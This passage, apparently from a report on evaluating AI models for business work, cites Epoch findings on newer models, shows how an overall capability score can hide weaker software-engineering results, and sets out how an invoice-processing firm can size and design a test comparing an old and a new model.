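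In the same study, the improvement was large enough on one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it. This fits the invoice example, where most of the saving comes when a firm can stop checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six newer models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for employees.

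An overall score can also hide differences between types of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on that index and gives Fable 5.1 two fewer, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the model that did worse on the benchmarks closest to its work.

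The invoice firm can find out by testing both models on old invoices, as it would before an update. Detecting a large improvement takes far fewer invoices than detecting a small one. If the firm gave each model a separate random sample, it would need about 280 invoices per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, and about 6,700 per model for a fall from 5% to 4%. Testing both models on the same invoices reduces these numbers, especially if the new model corrects old errors without adding new ones.

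The old invoices should include the poor scans and unusual layouts in their normal proportions. If the new model removes errors only from clear scans, a test on clear scans will make it look better than it is. Even after a good result, the firm should restart the full check when it switches to the new model, as it should after any update.
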